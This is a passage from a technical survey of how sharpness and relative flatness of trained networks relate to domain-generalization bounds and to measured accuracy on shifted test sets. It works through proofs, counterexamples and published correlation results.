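or five times the largest possible loss. If the pseudo-dimension is about the number of random features, the older bound's sampling terms come to about 16 for a model with 500 features. The new bound is much tighter there, although neither guarantees anything. For models with fewer than about 40 features, the older bound has the smaller sampling terms. The shorter proof reduces the new term from 5.0 to 0.83, which leaves only 0.17 for the training loss, the shift and $\epsilon$ before the bound reaches 1.

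The comparison sets the joint error in the older bound to zero, which makes that bound look better than it should. Because the core features are noisy, even an ideal classifier would have source and target errors that sum to about 0.28 on these data. Including this joint error would have slightly widened the new bound's advantage.

The choice of cells matters more, because having few cells only helps if $\epsilon$ is also small. Each of the three numbers that define a cell is a weighted average of all 200 features, with random positive weights, so two very different inputs can have the same three averages. For photographs, the averages would mostly reflect overall brightness, so a dog and a horse in similar light would probably share a cell. The construction doesn't ensure that the model's loss is similar for such inputs.

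These cells also ignore the labels, so each cell contains every one of its inputs with both possible labels. A classifier is right about one label and wrong about the other, so for the error rate, $\epsilon$ is 1 for any model and the robustness term $2\epsilon$ is 2. Giving each label its own cells removes this problem but doubles $K$ to 2,000, which raises the sampling term from 5.0 to 7.1. The cells would still mix very different inputs. The test therefore shows that the sampling term does not grow with the model, but not that the whole bound can be small.

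### Labels, target data and the fallback for many cells

Computing the distance requires knowing how often target examples fall into each cell. Since the cells divide labelled examples, this requires target labels in principle. The labels also let the theorem do without a joint error. If source and target have the same inputs but opposite labels, every example changes cell and the distance is 2, whereas counting inputs alone would give zero. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with estimation in earlier theory, where existing measures of how labels change for given inputs cannot be estimated.

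With labelled target data, the engineer can much more simply test the trained classifier on examples not used in training. With 500 such examples, the measured error is within about 0.061 of the true target error at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The cell-based bound uses the same data and is weaker. In domain generalization there are no target data, so the engineer would have to assume a value for the distance.

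One alternative that doesn't need target labels is to assume a limit on how much the labels change between domains. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes an earlier robustness bound based on *$\lambda$-shift*, a measure of how far the label probabilities in each region can change between domains. For each region, the bound uses the largest loss the classifier could have on the source examples if the label probabilities shifted by up to this amount.

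For models that are not robust with any manageable number of cells, Zou and colleagues replace the cell-based limit on the domain-shift gap with half the divergence between the domains. This is a separate bound, although they present it as the case $K\to\infty$. Its proof stops using the cells and returns to the difference between the two risks. In the cell-based bound, the sampling term grows without limit as $K$ does. The distance between two finite samples also tends towards 2 if no two examples are identical, because each example ends up alone in its cell.

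That proof then treats the set of labelled examples with a high loss as a set of inputs on which two models disagree. This step drops the joint error, so the fallback is guaranteed only if one model in the class labels both domains correctly. Even with the joint error restored, the fallback is as loose as the older bound for large networks.

Labelled target data would not be enough to compute $\epsilon$ either, because $\epsilon$ is a maximum over every possible example in the occupied cells, and nobody will collect most of those examples. Zou and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound based on the sharpness of the training loss, which the engineer can compute from the training set.

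## How flatness in the weights relates to tolerance of changed data

The robustness constant depends only on the network's predictions and the loss, but most sharpness measures also depend on how the weights are scaled. This makes it hard to bound the robustness constant using sharpness.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed how serious this problem is for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Therefore, multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves every prediction unchanged.

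Two weights are enough for an example. A network multiplies the input 1 by an inner weight $u$, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by an outer weight $v$. The correct output is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with $uv=1$ minimizes this loss and gives the same function, and the Hessian there is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}v^2&1\\1&u^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{tr}(H)=u^2+v^2.$$

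The trace of the Hessian is 2 at the weights $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,0.1)$. One eigenvalue is zero, so the largest equals the trace. Within a radius of 0.1, the loss can rise by about 0.01 at the first pair of weights and about 0.5 at the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large.

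Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition, based on the size of the connected region of low loss, has the opposite problem. In the example, this region lies between two hyperbolas and has infinite area, because it narrows too slowly as $u$ or $v$ grows. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network where neither layer's weights are all zero, so all those minima are equally flat by this definition.

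Sharpness-based bounds remain valid under rescaling, but the bound of Cha and colleagues, for example, can take very different values for two networks with identical target risk. A high value may therefore reflect only the scaling. A low value is more informative, since no rescaling can reduce the trace in the example to less than 2.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling the weights changes gradients as well as Hessians, so the objection to flatness based on rescaling would also apply to training by gradient descent. This is a fair defence of flatness as a practical guide, because gradient descent works well despite depending on the scaling. It is a weaker defence of inferring a function's behaviour from the curvature at one of its many equivalent weight settings.

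### Measures that do not change under rescaling

*Relative flatness* multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define it for one layer at a time. If the layer has a single output with weight vector $w$, and $H_w$ is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to those weights alone, then

$$\kappa(w)=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_w).$$

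With several outputs, the definition adds up $\langle w_s,w_t\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{st})$ over all pairs of outputs $s$ and $t$, where $H_{st}$ contains the second derivatives taken once with respect to the weights of $s$ and once with respect to those of $t$. Despite the name, a low relative flatness means a flat minimum. For the outer weight $v$ in the example, the curvature is $u^2$, so the relative flatness is $v^2u^2=1$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$.

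Rescaling whole layers leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, but rescaling a single unit that feeds the chosen layer may not. Take two features with a mean square of 1 each, outer weights $(1,1)$ and half the squared error as the loss. The relative flatness is then $2\cdot2=4$. Multiply one feature by 10 and divide its weight by 10, and it becomes $1.01\cdot101\approx102$, although the function is the same. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first normalizing each feature by its spread over the training sample. (Their theorem says to divide by the variance, but the invariance requires the standard deviation.)

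Relative flatness can also fall without any improvement in accuracy. For example, a classifier with logistic loss, a single feature equal to 1 and a weight of 5 has a relative flatness of about 0.17. Doubling the weight makes the classifier more confident without changing its predicted labels, and relative flatness drops to about 0.005.

Researchers have proposed several other invariant measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the Rényi entropy of the Hessian, which describes how evenly the curvature is spread over the eigenvalues. This entropy does not change when layers are rescaled, but it can change under non-linear transformations of the weights. According to the paper, measures with the same invariance can differ in how closely they follow generalization. Rescaling the weights affects which perturbations lie within SAM's radius, so *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) uses a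 distance derived from the loss surface instead.

Another approach uses the Fisher information matrix $G$, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights move. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) define sharpness as $\mathrm{tr}(G^{-1}H)$. A change of coordinates in weight space transforms $G$ and $H$ in the same way at a minimum, so the trace stays the same. They assume that $G$ has an inverse. But ReLU networks always have directions in which the weights can move without affecting any prediction, and $G$ is zero along them, so it has no inverse. In the two-weight example, with the usual Gaussian interpretation of squared error, $G$ equals $H$ at every minimum, and neither has an inverse. Dinh and colleagues had already noted that rescaling makes this kind of metric singular.

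In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues used only the diagonal of $G$ and added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that the resulting measure is only approximately invariant. Under layer-wise rescaling, the diagonal entries of $G$ and $H$ change by the same factors, so the error comes from the added constant. On MNIST digits, with batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512, their measure was 388, 12,285 and 71,656, while the ordinary trace was 0.8, 24.6 and 143.7. The ratio is always close to 500, so the Fisher matrix added almost no information in this test. The paper also presents a PAC-Bayes bound as proof that flatter minima generalize better, but the printed formula has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises.

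A flatness measure must be invariant to describe the function rather than its parameterization, but invariance does not connect the measure to changes in the data. Relative flatness does have this connection.

### From changed features to changed weights

Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of $m$ features that enters a layer with weights $w$. The layer only uses the product $w\phi(x)$. If a matrix $A$ describes a change in the features that is proportional to the features themselves, then

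$$w\big(\phi(x)+A\phi(x)\big)=(w+wA)\,\phi(x).$$

With a weight of 2 and a feature of 3, the output is 6. Making either the weight or the feature 10% larger raises the output to 6.6. At a minimum, changing the weight by a proportion $\beta$ raises the loss by about half the curvature times $(\beta w)^2$, which is why relative flatness includes the factor $\|w\|^2$.

The usual argument for flat minima rests on the assumption that a change in the data shifts the loss landscape sideways. Here the correspondence between changes in the data and changes in the weights is exact, but only for changes of this form that leave the correct labels the same. Petzka and colleagues use this correspondence to bound how much the average loss changes when the features are perturbed, a property they call *feature robustness*. Unlike Xu and Mannor's robustness, it requires no cells.

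Their theorem assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the empirical risk, that the loss and the later layers are twice differentiable, and that the correct label is constant within a distance $\beta\|\phi(x_i)\|$ of each training example's features. Let $A$ be a random orthogonal matrix, which turns every feature vector in a random direction without changing its length. Then, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and $\beta$,

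$$\left|\mathbb{E}_A\!\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(w(\phi(x_i)+\alpha A\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)\right]-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(w)\right|\le\frac{\beta^2}{2m}\,\kappa(w)+O(\beta^3).$$

For a single output, the proof takes three steps. The identity above turns the perturbation of the features into a perturbation $\alpha wA$ of the weights, which is the same for all training examples. A Taylor expansion around the minimum, where the gradient is zero, then gives

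$$\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(w+\alpha wA)-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(w)=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,(wA)\,H_w\,(wA)^{\top}+O(\alpha^3).$$

Finally, $wA$ is equally likely to point in any direction and always has length $\|w\|$. Its average squared component along each of the $m$ axes is therefore $\|w\|^2/m$, and the average of the quadratic term is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\|w\|^2}{m}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_w)=\frac{\alpha^2}{2m}\,\kappa(w).$$

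Since $A$ and $-A$ are equally likely, the gradient term would average to zero even away from a minimum. The theorem assumes a minimum mainly to ensure that $\kappa$ is not negative.

The average over random directions can be far below the worst case. With 100 features, a relative flatness of 200 and a perturbation of 10%, the theorem gives an average rise in loss of $0.01\cdot200/200=0.01$. If all the curvature is in one direction, however, a perturbation that moves the weights that way raises the loss by $\tfrac12\cdot0.01\cdot200=1$, which is 100 times as much. A domain shift may well be systematic. Sketches lack colour, for instance, so their features may all differ from those of photographs in similar ways.

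The theorem also covers only part of the target risk. Let $\widetilde{\mathcal{L}}$ be the average loss after randomly perturbing the training features, with the correct label for each perturbed example. Adding and subtracting it gives

$$\mathcal{L}_T=\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S+\big[\widetilde{\mathcal{L}}-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S\big]+\big[\mathcal{L}_T-\widetilde{\mathcal{L}}\big].$$

Relative flatness controls the difference between $\widetilde{\mathcal{L}}$ and the training loss. The remaining difference, between the target risk and $\widetilde{\mathcal{L}}$, is small only if the neighbourhoods of the training examples represent the target domain well. For example, if a model is trained on photographs and the features of the target sketches lie far from those of any photograph, a flat minimum does not make this remaining difference small.

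Petzka and colleagues study the single-domain case, where they call this remaining difference *representativeness*. Even there, their worst-case bound on it shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-2/(4+m)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the number of features. With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.27 for 10 features but 0.99 for the 2,048 features in the last layer of a ResNet-50. They expect the difference to be much smaller for real data than for the worst possible distribution.

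Relative flatness is based on the assumption that labels stay the same when features change slightly. This assumption fails if the correct output always equals the feature, as it might in a regression problem. A network that has learned a weight of 1 then has zero error on every possible input, yet its relative flatness is positive. For a simulated classification problem, Petzka and colleagues drew 100 datasets of 500 examples at each of several distances between the classes. Relative flatness correlated with the generalization gap when the classes were far apart, but the correlation weakened as the classes moved closer together and disappeared once labels were no longer locally constant.

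### A limit on the robustness constant

Zou and colleagues need more than an average, because the robustness constant $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in loss within any cell. They derive a limit on it for a simple network with $m$ ReLUs and $d$ inputs:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j\max(a_j^{\top}x,0).$$

Each inner weight vector $a_j$ is a random point on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. Training adjusts only the outer weights $w$, as in a linear model with random features.

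The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the prediction, and training finds the outer weights with the lowest average training loss. The intended losses are common regression losses, cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood.
- Within each cell, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the labelled example $z=(x,y)$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two examples.
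- In each cell, the training example with the highest loss is within a distance $r$ of a point where the loss is the lowest in the cell. Zou and colleagues write this distance as $\rho_{\max}(L)/L$.
- All inputs have the same squared length $R$, and each product $a_j^{\top}x$ has a rotationally invariant distribution.
- The network has many more ReLUs than inputs.

The conclusion is that, with probability at least $p$ over the random inner weights,

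$$\epsilon\le\frac{r^2}{2}\left(\Big[n'+O\!\Big(\frac dm\Big)\Big]\kappa(w)+\frac43Lr\right).$$

The number $n'$ lies between 1 and $n$, and compares the training example with the greatest curvature to the average one. The probability is

$$p=\min\left\{\frac2\pi\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt R},\ \left|1-\sqrt{\frac{2d-4}{\pi R}}\;e^{1/(4d-9)}\right|\right\}.$$

For 100 inputs, $p$ is about 0.21 if $R=100$, 0.44 if $R=200$ and 0.92 if $R=10{,}000$.

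The assumption about the Hessian is demanding for ReLU networks. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at the boundaries where a unit switches on or off, so the loss is generally smooth only within a cell that no boundary crosses. With 20 inputs and 1,000 units, the boundaries cut the input space into more than $10^{40}$ regions. The cell-based bound requires a manageable number of cells, so the inputs must fall within a tiny fraction of those regions.

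### From curvature in the data to curvature in the weights

The two-weight example shows why a limit of this kind is plausible. For a general input $x$, the loss is $\tfrac12(uvx-1)^2$. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature is $u^2v^2$ in the input and $u^2x^2$ in the outer weight $v$. Multiplying the first by $x^2$ and the second by $v^2$ gives $u^2v^2x^2$ in both cases. The proof by Zou and colleagues is in effect a version of this argument for many weights, with inequalities instead of an equality.

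It begins by identifying $\epsilon$ with the largest difference, over all cells, between the highest training loss $\ell(z_i)$ and the lowest loss $\ell(z_i^*)$ in the same cell. A Taylor expansion around $z_i^*$ gives

$$\ell(z_i)-\ell(z_i^*)\le\nabla\ell(z_i^*)^{\top}(z_i-z_i^*)+\tfrac12\|\nabla^2\ell(z_i^*)\|\,r^2+\tfrac L6r^3.$$

The proof sets the gradient term to zero because $z_i^*$ is a minimum. It then replaces the Hessian at $z_i^*$ with the Hessian at the training example, which adds at most $Lr$ to its norm. The terms in $L$ add up to $\tfrac12Lr^3+\tfrac16Lr^3=\tfrac23Lr^3$, and together with the remaining term this gives

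$$\epsilon\le\max_i\frac{r^2}{2}\left(\|\nabla^2\ell(z_i)\|+\frac43Lr\right).$$

The next step is to calculate the curvature in the data. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the prediction is linear in $x$, with slope

$$g=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{\text{active }j}w_ja_j.$$

If $\ell''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, the Hessian in the input is $\ell''gg^{\top}$, and its norm is

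$$\ell''\|g\|^2\le\frac{\ell''\|w\|^2}{d}\sum_{\text{active }j}\|a_j\|^2.$$

Relative flatness has almost the same form. With $\ell''_k$ for the second derivative at training example $x_k$,

$$\kappa(w)=\frac{\|w\|^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\ell''_k}{d}\sum_{\text{active }j}(a_j^{\top}x_k)^2.$$

Both expressions contain $\|w\|^2$, which the ordinary trace of the Hessian lacks. The curvature in the data has $\|a_j\|^2$ where relative flatness has $(a_j^{\top}x_k)^2$, and it is for one training example, while relative flatness averages over all of them.

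The probability $p$ comes from replacing $\|a_j\|^2$ with $(a_j^{\top}x_k)^2$. Zou and colleagues calculate the probability that $(a^{\top}x)^2\ge\|a\|^2$ for a single random vector, then apply the result to the whole sum. This step is invalid, but a better argument works for wide networks. The average of $(a_j^{\top}x)^2$ over many active units is close to $R$, while $\|a_j\|^2$ is exactly $d$. For any one input, the inequality for the sum therefore almost certainly holds if $R$ is well above $d$ and almost certainly fails if $R$ is well below it. With 100 inputs, $R=200$ and 1,000 units, it is nearly certain to hold, although the formula gives a probability of only 0.44.

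The factor $n'$ comes from replacing the curvature of one example with the average over the training set. It ranges from 1, when all training examples have the same curvature, to $n$, when one example has all of it. Classifiers can come close to $n$ because confident predictions have almost no curvature under cross-entropy. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 examples have a predicted probability of 0.9999 for the correct answer and one has 0.5. If the same number of units is active for each example, $n'$ is about 2,000.

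The main text also defines $\kappa$ using the sum of the training losses, while the proof uses their average, as above. With the sum, the factor $n'$ would be unnecessary, because no single example can have more curvature than all of them together.

The label is part of $z$, so it needs separate treatment. The proof adds the loss's curvature in the label to its curvature in the input and counts the label's contribution as part of the small $O(d/m)$ term. This step uses an inequality for positive semidefinite matrices, a condition that squared error satisfies but cross-entropy does not, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Giving each label its own cells avoids the problem, since the label then cannot vary within a cell.

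### The combined bound and what can be computed

Substituting this limit for $\epsilon$ in the cell-based bound gives the sharpness-based bound that Zou and colleagues were aiming for:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_T(w)\le{}&\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(w)+M\,d(S,\widehat T)+r^2\left(\Big[n'+O\!\Big(\frac dm\Big)\Big]\kappa(w)+\frac43Lr\right)\\
&+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.
\end{aligned}$$

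The cell-based bound can fail with probability $\delta$ and the limit on $\epsilon$ with probability $1-p$, so both hold together with probability at least $p-\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$ and 100 inputs, this lower bound is about 0.16 for $R=100$ and 0.87 for $R=10{,}000$.

With $r=0.1$, $\kappa=10$ and $L=1$, the sharpness term is about 0.10 if $n'=1$. If $n'$ is 2,000, as in the example of the confident classifier, it is about 200.

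| Quantity | Meaning | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| $\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S$ | Training loss | From the training data |
| $\kappa(w)$ | Relative flatness of the outer weights | From the training data and weights |
| $n'$ | Greatest curvature relative to the average | From the training data and weights |
| $r$ | Distance to the lowest loss in a cell | By searching each occupied cell |
| $L$ | How fast the curvature changes in a cell | From a limit based on the loss and weights |
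| $d(S,\widehat T)$ | Difference in the cells' shares | From labelled target examples |
| $K$, $M$ | Number of cells, largest possible loss | Fixed in advance |

The training set is therefore enough to compute sharpness, but not the whole bound. Computing $\epsilon$ is intractable because it requires a search within each cell. Zou and colleagues instead attribute this to the target distribution being inaccessible, but anyone with the trained network can calculate its loss on any hypothetical labelled example. Only the distance $d(S,\widehat T)$ requires target data.

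Unlike the bound of Cha and colleagues, this one multiplies curvature by a squared distance, as the argument about a sideways shift does. But $r$ is a distance within a cell of the source data, not between the domains, so the sharpness term is the same however much the target differs from the source.

### Two gaps in the proof

If $\epsilon$ is the highest training loss minus the lowest loss in the cell, it bounds how far a new example's loss can fall below the training losses, but not how far it can rise above the highest training loss there, which matters most for a guarantee.

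Suppose that in some cell the network's prediction equals its single input, the correct output is 1, and the only training example has an input of 1. That example's squared error is zero, the lowest loss in the cell, so the distance $r$ can be zero and the theorem gives $\epsilon=0$. But an example in the same cell with an input of 1.2 and the same label has a loss of 0.04. The theorem would also give $\epsilon=0$ whenever a network fits all its training labels exactly under squared error, however sharp the minimum is.

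The other gap is the missing gradient term, which is zero at a minimum inside a cell but not necessarily at one on the boundary. For example, if the loss is $\tfrac12x^2$ in a cell from 0.5 to 1, the lowest loss is at 0.5, where the slope is 0.5. The loss at a training example at 1 is higher by $\tfrac12(1-0.25)=0.375$. Without the gradient term, the formula gives only $\tfrac12\cdot0.5^2=0.125$, plus a term in $L$ that can be arbitrarily small because the curvature is constant.

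Minima on the boundary are common. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the prediction for the correct class becomes more confident, so it has no interior minimum in any cell where only one label applies and the prediction is linear and not constant. Small cells make the problem worse. Zou and colleagues argue that the sharpness term comes to dominate as cells shrink, because the term in $L$ shrinks faster. But the missing gradient term is proportional to $r$, so it shrinks more slowly than the sharpness term, which is proportional to $r^2$.

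A corollary to the theorem replaces the term in $L$ with a constant and averages over the data and the random weights. It needs further assumptions, including a positive lower bound on $\ell''$. Its proof uses the same two steps.

### What survives

Both gaps close if the Taylor expansion starts from the training example instead of the minimum. Assume that each cell is convex, has a single label, lies within one linear region of the network and is at most $D$ wide. Let $G$ now be the steepest slope of the loss in the input at any training example, and $C$ the largest norm of its Hessian there. For any training example $z$ and any other point $z'$ in the same cell,

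$$|\ell(z')-\ell(z)|\le GD+\frac{D^2}{2}\left(C+\frac{LD}{3}\right).$$

This covers new examples with both higher and lower losses, and does not require searching for the lowest loss in each cell. If the inputs' squared length is clearly above $d$ and the network is wide enough for the inequality to hold at every training example, the earlier comparison of curvatures shows that $C$ is at most $n'\kappa(w)$ with high probability. Relative flatness is therefore linked to robustness for this type of network.

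The new slope term $GD$ makes flatness less important. Under squared error, it is zero if the network fits every training label exactly, because the slope of the loss is then zero at each training example. Under cross-entropy, it is usually much larger than the curvature term. For example, if the predicted probability of the correct answer is 0.99 and moving across the cell can change the network's output by 0.1, the slope term is 0.001 and the curvature term is about 0.00005.

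Relative flatness is also an indirect way to measure $C$, which an engineer can calculate directly from the network as the largest value of $\ell''\|g\|^2$ over the training examples. Replacing $C$ with $n'\kappa(w)$ makes the bound looser. If the outer weights had random signs, the inequality for $\|g\|^2$ would overstate it by a factor of about $m$, or about 1,000 for a network with 1,000 units. The feature-robustness theorem avoids this by averaging over directions, which gives it the factor of $1/m$, but a robustness constant can't use that average because it has to cover the worst direction.

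Zou and colleagues also state versions of the result for ridge regression and for two-layer *diagonal linear networks*. These networks multiply each input by a product of two weights and add up the results. With an exponential loss, training keeps lowering the loss without ever reaching a minimum, so the statement uses the highest sharpness from some training step $T_\epsilon$ onwards:

$$\epsilon\le\tilde c_2\sup_{t>T_\epsilon}\kappa(\theta(t),S).$$

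The strength of this result depends on the constant $\tilde c_2$, which the statement does not specify. If the constant can differ from one trained network to the next, some value will always make the statement true as long as $\epsilon$ is finite and the sharpness is not zero. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no unified theorem that covers more general networks with fewer assumptions.

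## Does measured sharpness predict accuracy on new domains?

A sharpness measure could be useful even if every bound that contains it is vacuous. Yu and colleagues list flatness among the properties that researchers study when they have no test data from the target domain. If flatter solutions tend to do better on new domains, an engineer with ten trained networks and no data from the target domain can pick the flattest. To test whether they do, researchers train many networks, measure each one's sharpness and its error on the target domain, and compute the correlation between the two.

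Most of the correlations below are Kendall rank correlations, written $\tau$. $\tau$ is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher target error, minus the share in which it does not, so a positive value means that flatter models tend to have lower target error. With $\tau=0.4$, the sharper model has the higher error in 70% of pairs, and with $\tau=-0.4$, in 30%. If sharpness and error are unrelated, $\tau$ falls within about $\pm0.34$ in 95% of samples of 18 models, and within about $\pm0.18$ in 95% of samples of 56 models.

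### Rotated digits, PACS and tissue images

The main supporting evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who tested their theory on three datasets. One of these, RotatedMNIST, contains handwritten digits at six angles from 0° to 75°. They trained small fully connected networks on five of the angles and tested on the sixth, using ERM and three other training methods with six random seeds each. They computed relative flatness, the curvature multiplied by the squared size of the weights, on the training domains. Flatter networks were more accurate at the unseen angle. They reached the same conclusion from separate plots for each method and angle, with 12 runs per plot.

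The PACS experiments used each style in turn as the target, with 60 ERM models per target trained with different seeds and hyperparameters. The third dataset, Camelyon17, has 455,954 images of normal and tumour tissue from five hospitals, one of which is the target. The experiments on it used 18 ERM models. The paper reports a "clear correlation" between sharpness and target accuracy on both PACS and Camelyon17, but gives no correlation coefficient for any of the three datasets.

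For PACS and Camelyon17, sharpness is measured only in the last layer, so it leaves out the curvature of the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights. Zou and colleagues also adjusted the results before pooling them. On PACS they aligned the four target styles by their mean performance, which is reasonable because some styles are harder than others and the aim is to compare models on the same target. On RotatedMNIST they pooled only the four middle angles and aligned the scales of the different training methods, whose features differ in size. Aligning the scales removes much of the difference between methods. The pooled plot can therefore show that flatter ERM runs outperform sharper ERM runs, but it is poor evidence that a method with flatter solutions outperforms one with sharper solutions.

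A correlation among models with different hyperparameters also has a simpler explanation. A badly chosen learning rate can leave a network both sharp and inaccurate in every domain. Sharpness would then predict target accuracy, but so would accuracy on held-out source data, which is much easier to compute.

### Source accuracy as the predictor to beat

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, studied about 12,000 ERM models on RotatedMNIST, PACS and VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources. For each choice of training domains, they drew 100 random settings of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout. The networks had 386,000 to 25 million weights. They made half of each target dataset available for computing predictors and measured the target error on the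 other half.

Source validation accuracy predicted target accuracy well, but target accuracy still varied considerably among models with the same source accuracy. A useful sharpness measure would have to explain some of that variation.

The classical theory of Ben-David and colleagues explained little of the variation in accuracy on new domains. Vedantam and colleagues estimated the terms of its bound in each network's own feature space. The joint error was mostly small, as the theory assumes. But many networks generalized well even though a classifier could easily tell their source features from their target features, so the divergence between the two predicted accuracy poorly.

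Several quantities without a theory behind them did better, including the entropy of the predictions, the slope of the network's output with respect to its input, and measures based on the Fisher information. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the version of sharpness in this study did not correlate well with OOD generalization. The Fisher measures succeeded even though Fisher information is also a kind of curvature. It equals the average Hessian that the loss would have if the labels came from the model's own predictions. Because it needs no true labels, it can be computed on target inputs, while ordinary sharpness on the source data does not use them.

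### Vision transformers and fine-tuned CLIP models

Andriushchenko and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, mostly on transformers. They used *adaptive sharpness*, which allows larger perturbations to larger weights, so rescaling the layers does not change it. Rescaling the final outputs does change it, because a more confident classifier can have lower sharpness with the same predicted labels. They therefore computed each measure twice, on the raw outputs and on outputs divided by their spread.

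One pool had 56 vision transformers of the same size, trained on the ImageNet photographs with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their error on ordinary ImageNet test images ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Another had CLIP, which was trained on a much larger collection of captioned images, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with random hyperparameters. The shifted test sets were ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions). The table gives $\tau$ between sharpness and error. The worst-case rows use a radius of 0.002, and the average-case rows use the smallest radius tested for each pool.

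| Models and sharpness measure | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst case, raw | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| From scratch, worst case, normalized | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| From scratch, average case, raw | −0.55 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| From scratch, average case, normalized | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
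| CLIP, worst case, raw | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| CLIP, worst case, normalized | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| CLIP, average case, raw | 0.13 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| CLIP, average case, normalized | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.46 |

For the models trained from scratch, the sign of the correlation depends on the measure. On every test set, the results for normalized average-case sharpness support the idea that flatter minima generalize better, while the results for the same measure on raw outputs contradict it. The sign can also depend on the radius. For raw average-case sharpness, increasing the radius from 0.05 to 0.2 moves the correlation on ImageNet-R from $-0.40$ to $0.26$. The main text concentrates on worst-case measures and concludes that sharpness doesn't capture generalization. It gives fairly little attention to the positive correlations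 for normalized average-case sharpness.

The correlations in that row do not hold for other models. For the CLIP models, every correlation in the table on the four shifted sets is negative, although normalized average-case sharpness reaches 0.26 on ImageNet-R at a radius of 0.004, which is not in the table. In another pool of transformers, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset and then fine-tuned, all twelve combinations of measure and radius correlate negatively with error on ImageNet-R, from $-0.01$ to $-0.46$. The best measure on the first pool would therefore have misled an engineer who used it on the others.

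### Language models that differ only in their random seed

The same study includes a pool of models that differ only in random seed, so hyperparameters cannot distort the result. Other researchers had created the pool by fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the models did about equally well on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one part of HANS, a test set in which sentences share many words without one following from the other.

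Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 50 of these models. Worst-case sharpness had almost no correlation with MNLI error ($\tau$ between $-0.11$ and $0.05$) and a weak negative correlation with error on the three parts of HANS ($\tau$ between $-0.07$ and $-0.24$). Average-case sharpness had a stronger correlation on the part of HANS that tests word overlap, but there sharper models tended to have lower error, with $\tau$ as low as $-0.58$, far outside the range that chance would explain for 50 models. On another part, $\tau$ was slightly positive, at most $0.24$. Picking the flattest model would therefore not have been a good rule, even among models with the same training recipe and nearly the same source accuracy.

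### Corrupted images and groups with the same augmentation

Transformers, large datasets and incomplete training might each have hidden a relation that exists in the classical setting. To test this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, the radius of SAM, the augmentation and the use of mixup, which trains on blends of two images. They kept only networks with at most 1% training error and tested them on ordinary images and on CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur.

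For the ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with ordinary test error among networks that shared augmentation and mixup settings. Across all the networks, the correlation for worst-case adaptive sharpness was only 0.30 when outputs were normalized and $-0.36$ when they were not. On corrupted images, these correlations fell to 0.18 and $-0.42$, and the pattern within groups was also less clear.

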